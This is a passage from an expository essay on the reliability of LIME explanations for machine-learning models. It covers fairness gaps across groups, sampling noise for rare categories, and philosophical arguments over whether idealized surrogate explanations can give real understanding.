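They also fitted LIME's surrogate using a technique called Just Train Twice, which fits the surrogate once, finds the perturbed samples it puts on the wrong side of the threshold, and gives them extra weight in a second fit. This does not require knowing anyone's group. For neural networks, it reduced the gap in AUROC on three of the four datasets, but the improvement was statistically significant only on the income data, and only at the lenient 10% level. It made no difference on the reoffending data. Letting LIME name more features may also help, since gaps were larger when explanations were shorter.

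The harm from these gaps depends on how decision-makers use the explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation for each law-school applicant, and they estimated that unequal explanations could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applications. The estimate is speculative because it assumes that a poor explanation lowers the officer's accuracy from 93% to 90% when the model is right and raises it from 65% to 68% when the model is wrong. The 93% and 65% figures came from an experiment on beer reviews, and the researchers chose the 90% and 68% figures themselves.

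Making explanations equally accurate for every group would not be enough. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that equal attributions across groups are necessary but not sufficient for everyone to be able to understand and act on explanations. No one intended any of the gaps described here, but developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead.

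### Near boundaries and in rare categories

Explanations may also be worse for some types of input. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) trained a neural network to predict the energy use of 2,503 buildings from their age, size and type. They report that LIME's explanations varied more between runs for buildings "near building type boundaries". LIME's explanations were very consistent for a second network, which detected faults in power systems and had a nearly linear decision boundary in most places.

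This is weak evidence for clustering, because the remark about building types comes without figures. It is also unclear what being near a boundary means when every building is recorded as exactly one of four types. It might mean, for example, a house whose size and age resemble those of a typical office. Nanduri and colleagues also say that LIME fitted the energy network poorly because energy use depended on building type in a very non-linear way. If so, the underlying problem would be the shape of the model.

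Being near a decision boundary is not enough to make an explanation bad. Take a logistic model with one feature, whose score $p$ follows an S-shaped curve. The curvature at any point is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

The curve's second derivative is zero at $p = 0.5$, so the curve is almost straight at the boundary, and a linear surrogate fitted to a small neighbourhood fits very well there. The curve bends most at scores of about 0.21 and 0.79. A surrogate near the boundary is more likely to imply the wrong label, because a small error is enough to change it, but its coefficients may be more accurate than those for a more confident prediction. Distance from the boundary is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the coefficients unless the boundary is irregular.

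Rare categories cause a more predictable problem, because LIME generates few samples that contain them. By default, when LIME alters a categorical feature, it draws the new value according to how common each category is in the training data. In the energy data, 58.4% of buildings are residential and 2.3% are institutional, so out of 5,000 perturbed samples, about 2,920 would be residential and only about 115 institutional.

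The coefficient for building type compares the samples that share the instance's type with those that don't. If the samples have similar weights and the scores vary equally in both sets, the sampling noise in this comparison is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{same}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{other}}}}$$

where the two $n$'s are the numbers of samples in each set. That gives 0.029 for a residential building and 0.094 for an institutional one, so the coefficient is about three times as noisy for the rare type. LIME would need about 54,000 samples to explain an institutional building as precisely as it explains a residential one with 5,000.

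## Whether an inaccurate explanation is a failed one

Under the tests described so far, an explanation fails if it misdescribes the model. Some philosophers think this is too strict, because scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. If these philosophers are right, some of the errors found in those tests may be harmless simplifications.

### The rationalization objection

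Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black-box models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. She wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use models they can read directly. This may be realistic for lenders, who mostly use tabular data. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* cites leading scholars who think black boxes are probably no more accurate than readable models on such data.

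*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case about medicine. In a readable model, the function that produces an output also explains it. A surrogate is a different function, fitted afterwards, so its reasons need not be the original model's actual reasons. The paper calls such reasons rationalizations and says that people who rely on them get only "ersatz understanding".

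Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates this as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the black-box model.
2. The surrogate does not reproduce the model's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that methods like LIME don't provide significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises. He points out that if a simple surrogate matched the model everywhere, people could use the surrogate and discard the model.

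That reasoning fits global surrogates better than LIME's local ones. LIME has to query the black-box model to fit each new surrogate, so even a perfect set of local surrogates could not replace the model. Some of LIME's surrogates are perfect, because the model is additive throughout the neighbourhood. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) quotes Rudin as saying that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A linear surrogate must be wrong somewhere if the model is non-linear, but it may still be right about the prediction it explains.

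### Fleisher's defence

Fleisher rejects the third premise. His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. The law comes from a model that assumes molecules take up negligible space and do not attract each other. No such molecules exist, yet the law predicts pressure well in many conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. Philosophers call such deliberately false assumptions idealizations.

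Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates have the same three benefits as successful idealizations. First, they are simple enough for people to follow. Second, they show what makes no difference. The ideal gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero, which shows physicists that they can ignore them, and LIME leaves unimportant features out of its list. Third, they isolate one pattern among many. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, because these assumptions remove everything except the long-term benefit of sharing. He argues that LIME similarly isolates the effects of small changes to the instance.

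He acknowledges that a useless model can also be simple. The three benefits are evidence of a good idealization only if the model also predicts well, and LIME's results raise doubts about two of them. A physicist knows that the zero in the gas law is false and why it is there, but someone who sees that age is missing from LIME's list can't tell whether age made no difference or LIME's bins cancelled its coefficient. LIME also doesn't isolate small changes in tabular data, because its default neighbourhood is too wide.

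Fleisher also sets a standard that researchers can check. He says a person understands a decision if they grasp information about its causes and can use it, for instance to work out how the decision might have gone differently. White and d'Avila Garcez tested something close to this by checking LIME's estimates of what would flip a decision, and most were wrong. Their test was strict, but many of LIME's explanations would probably fail Fleisher's standard too.

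His conclusion allows for this. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from giving real understanding, and he concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, partly because explanation methods often disagree. His argument refutes the claim that LIME's explanations always fail, but it doesn't show that most of them succeed.

### Sullivan's three rules

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but asks what separates good idealizations from bad ones. Her example of a bad one is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption.

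The theory of idealization that she applies to LIME allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition because the molecular interactions it leaves out barely affect the pressure of a hot, thin gas. The nitrogen model failed because it distorted how far road pollution travels, which affects who is to blame.

She turns this into three possible rules for explanations. Let $b$ be the black-box model, $e$ the surrogate, $X$ the instance's full set of features, and $I_e$ the features the explanation treats as irrelevant.

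$$\text{map:}\quad b(x) = e(x) \;\text{ for every input } x$$

$$\text{elimination:}\quad b(X - Y) = b(X) \;\text{ for every } Y \subset I_e$$

$$\text{prob:}\quad P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$$

The map rule requires the surrogate and the model to give the same output everywhere. LIME fails it, as any local method would for a non-linear model. Sullivan objects that the rule ignores which features the explanation names. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode and a surrogate uses district. If postcode and district always vary together among real applicants, the outputs match for all of them, but the explanation names the wrong feature.

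The elimination rule is a direct check on the features. Removing any feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant should leave the decision unchanged. For example, a model might refuse anyone who has a recent default, or who has both a low income and high debts. Removing a feature here means replacing its value with a harmless one.

| Applicant | Feature the explanation names | Decision after removing the others | Elimination |
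|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default, good income, low debts | default | refused | passes |
| No default, low income, high debts | income | approved | fails |
| Recent default, low income, high debts | default | refused | passes |

High debts made no difference to the third applicant's refusal but were essential to the second's. This means that if the rule passes for one applicant, that is no evidence that it will pass for another, even with the same model and settings, so someone has to test it separately for each decision. Sullivan considers this a drawback, but it also means that LIME can succeed on some decisions and fail on others.

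The full test takes a lot of computation, because an explanation that names five of 20 features leaves over 32,000 combinations of the other 15 to remove. Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured the rule. The sufficiency tests described earlier come close, but they remove all the unnamed features at once, so two unnamed features with opposite effects could cancel out even though removing either one alone would change the decision.

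An explanation that passes could still be wrong in some respects. The rule doesn't check signs or sizes, and an explanation that named every feature would pass automatically. The rule also doesn't show what would help the applicant. The third applicant, for example, could pay off the default and be refused again because of low income and high debts.

The prob rule relaxes either of the other rules by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold $t$. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method agreed with the black-box model nearly 85% of the time and LIME often did worse. She thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low, because the features an explanation keeps are supposed to guarantee the decision. If they produce it only four times in five, something the explanation left out made the difference in the remaining case. Agreement can also be high because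 a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, as the bar-exam results showed.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP commonly fail as idealizations of this kind. Her evidence is that they agree imperfectly with the models they explain and that researchers have easily fooled them, including in experiments where they missed the most important feature. No one had run the elimination test, so her conclusion is a reasoned judgement rather than a measured failure rate.

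She also considers a less demanding standard. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses, and engineers could use LIME alongside SHAP and other methods in the same way. But they would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once may confuse ordinary users.

### Whether LIME's limits are known

The gas law has another advantage that LIME may lack: physicists know when it stops working. They can write the behaviour of a real gas as a series of corrections to the law,

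$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\rho + C\rho^2 + \dots$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the gas and $B$ and $C$ depend on the gas and its temperature. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. If the first correction is 1% at some density, it is about 10% at ten times that density. A physicist who has measured the pressure and temperature can tell in advance whether the law will be accurate enough.

A model that depends on which words are present can also be written as a series, with single words first, then pairs, then larger groups. For the altered two-word review discussed earlier, the series is

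$$f = 0.5 + 0.3a - 0.3b + 0.4ab$$

A linear surrogate has no term for $ab$, which is the largest effect here. Nothing guarantees that the later terms in such a series are small. If a model is smooth and its features are continuous, shrinking the neighbourhood works like lowering the density, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. But a neighbourhood in text can't be shrunk indefinitely, because the smallest possible change is a whole word.

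LIME's limits are partly known in theory, since the proofs discussed earlier identify interactions and binning as causes of error. But a user can't see how strongly a black-box model's features interact, whereas a physicist can read a pressure gauge. To find out whether the linear surrogate was adequate, the user would have to query the model again and fit a surrogate that includes pairs of features, as SPEX does. This is possible for any single prediction, but it has to be done after the explanation and often takes considerable computation.

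It is also unclear where a LIME explanation is supposed to hold. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, point out that LIME depends on the choice of neighbourhood, but that no one has specified what aspect of an explanation this choice is meant to control. As Sullivan notes, people who use the gas law also tend to know enough physics to recognise its false assumptions, while many people who receive AI explanations know little about machine learning. For both reasons, the analogy with the gas law is weak, at least for LIME as people ordinarily use it.

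### Explanations that could be refuted

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanations based on methods like LIME should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" of evolutionary biology, in which someone can invent an advantage for any trait. A good test should also produce a result that is likely if the explanation is true and unlikely if a rival explanation is.

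For example, LIME might attribute a loan refusal to low income when the reason was the applicant's postcode. Both explanations fit the refusal, but if the lender raises the income in the application without changing the postcode, the first predicts approval and the second predicts another refusal. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and approval has a probability of 95% under the first and 5% under the second. An approval would then raise the probability of the income explanation from 50% to 95%.

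One of Boge and Mosig's real cases is a network that detected tumours in images of tissue. A map of the pixels that mattered most suggested that the network had found cancerous regions, but it might have been responding to bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to locate the tumours independently, and the results matched the map. In another case, maps from a different network matched what biologists already knew about a type of tumour. Boge and Mosig consider this weaker evidence, because the researchers had used that knowledge to interpret the maps.

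Boge and Mosig mainly want to explain the world, and they treat the model's explanation as a source of hypotheses. A scientist can then tolerate many wrong explanations, as long as experiments rule them out before anyone relies on them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. They consider faithfulness usually necessary but not sufficient, and say that whether some of it can be traded for usability depends entirely on the task. The group of ten, which includes Rudin, still prefers readable models where they are feasible, but accepts that methods applied afterwards are often the only ones available for large language models and many other modern systems.

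They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People can evidently find an explanation helpful without knowing whether it is accurate, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of understanding.

### How the purpose sets the tolerable error rate

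A developer looking for faults can tolerate a fairly high error rate, because the same fault can show up in many explanations. Suppose a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" in 25 posts, and LIME has an independent 80% chance of listing the word for each post. The chance that the word appears in fewer than half of the explanations is less than one in 2,000. Sullivan accepts the looser prob rule for this kind of work.

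However, this works only if the errors are scattered. If LIME's settings cancel a feature's coefficient in every explanation, reading more of them will not reveal it. False alarms are also less serious than omissions, because a developer who wrongly suspects "Posting" can delete the word and see that the scores don't change, while an omission gives them nothing to check.

In medicine, the purpose of an explanation may be a better diagnosis. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue that explanations can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate even if they don't replicate the model's reasoning, and can also improve what they call functional understanding of the system. An experiment could settle the claim about accuracy, and *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, points to randomised trials for high-risk uses.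 If doctors who saw LIME's explanations made fewer mistakes than doctors who saw only the predictions, the explanations would have served their purpose. But the trial would not show that the explanations were faithful, and unfaithful ones would still be a poor basis for telling a patient why the system reached its conclusion.

An applicant refused a loan, unlike the developer, gets only one explanation and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Fleisher himself says that a lender who blames low income fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation unless low income really drove the decision. Sullivan similarly notes that users may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one. If a lender refuses 10,000 people and 20% of its explanations name the wrong reason, 2,000 people receive a false explanation.

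The applicant may instead want to know what to change, which Sullivan treats as a separate purpose. If a model refused someone a loan mainly because of her gender, paying off a debt might still get her the loan. Advice to do so would be useful, but as an explanation of the refusal it would be false and would hide the discrimination.

A lender can use an unreliable method more safely by checking each explanation before sending it. If the lender caught 90% of the 2,000 false explanations and rejected none of the true ones, it would send 8,200 explanations, of which 200 (2.4%) would be false. The other 1,800 applicants would need an explanation from another method or from a person who had examined the decision.
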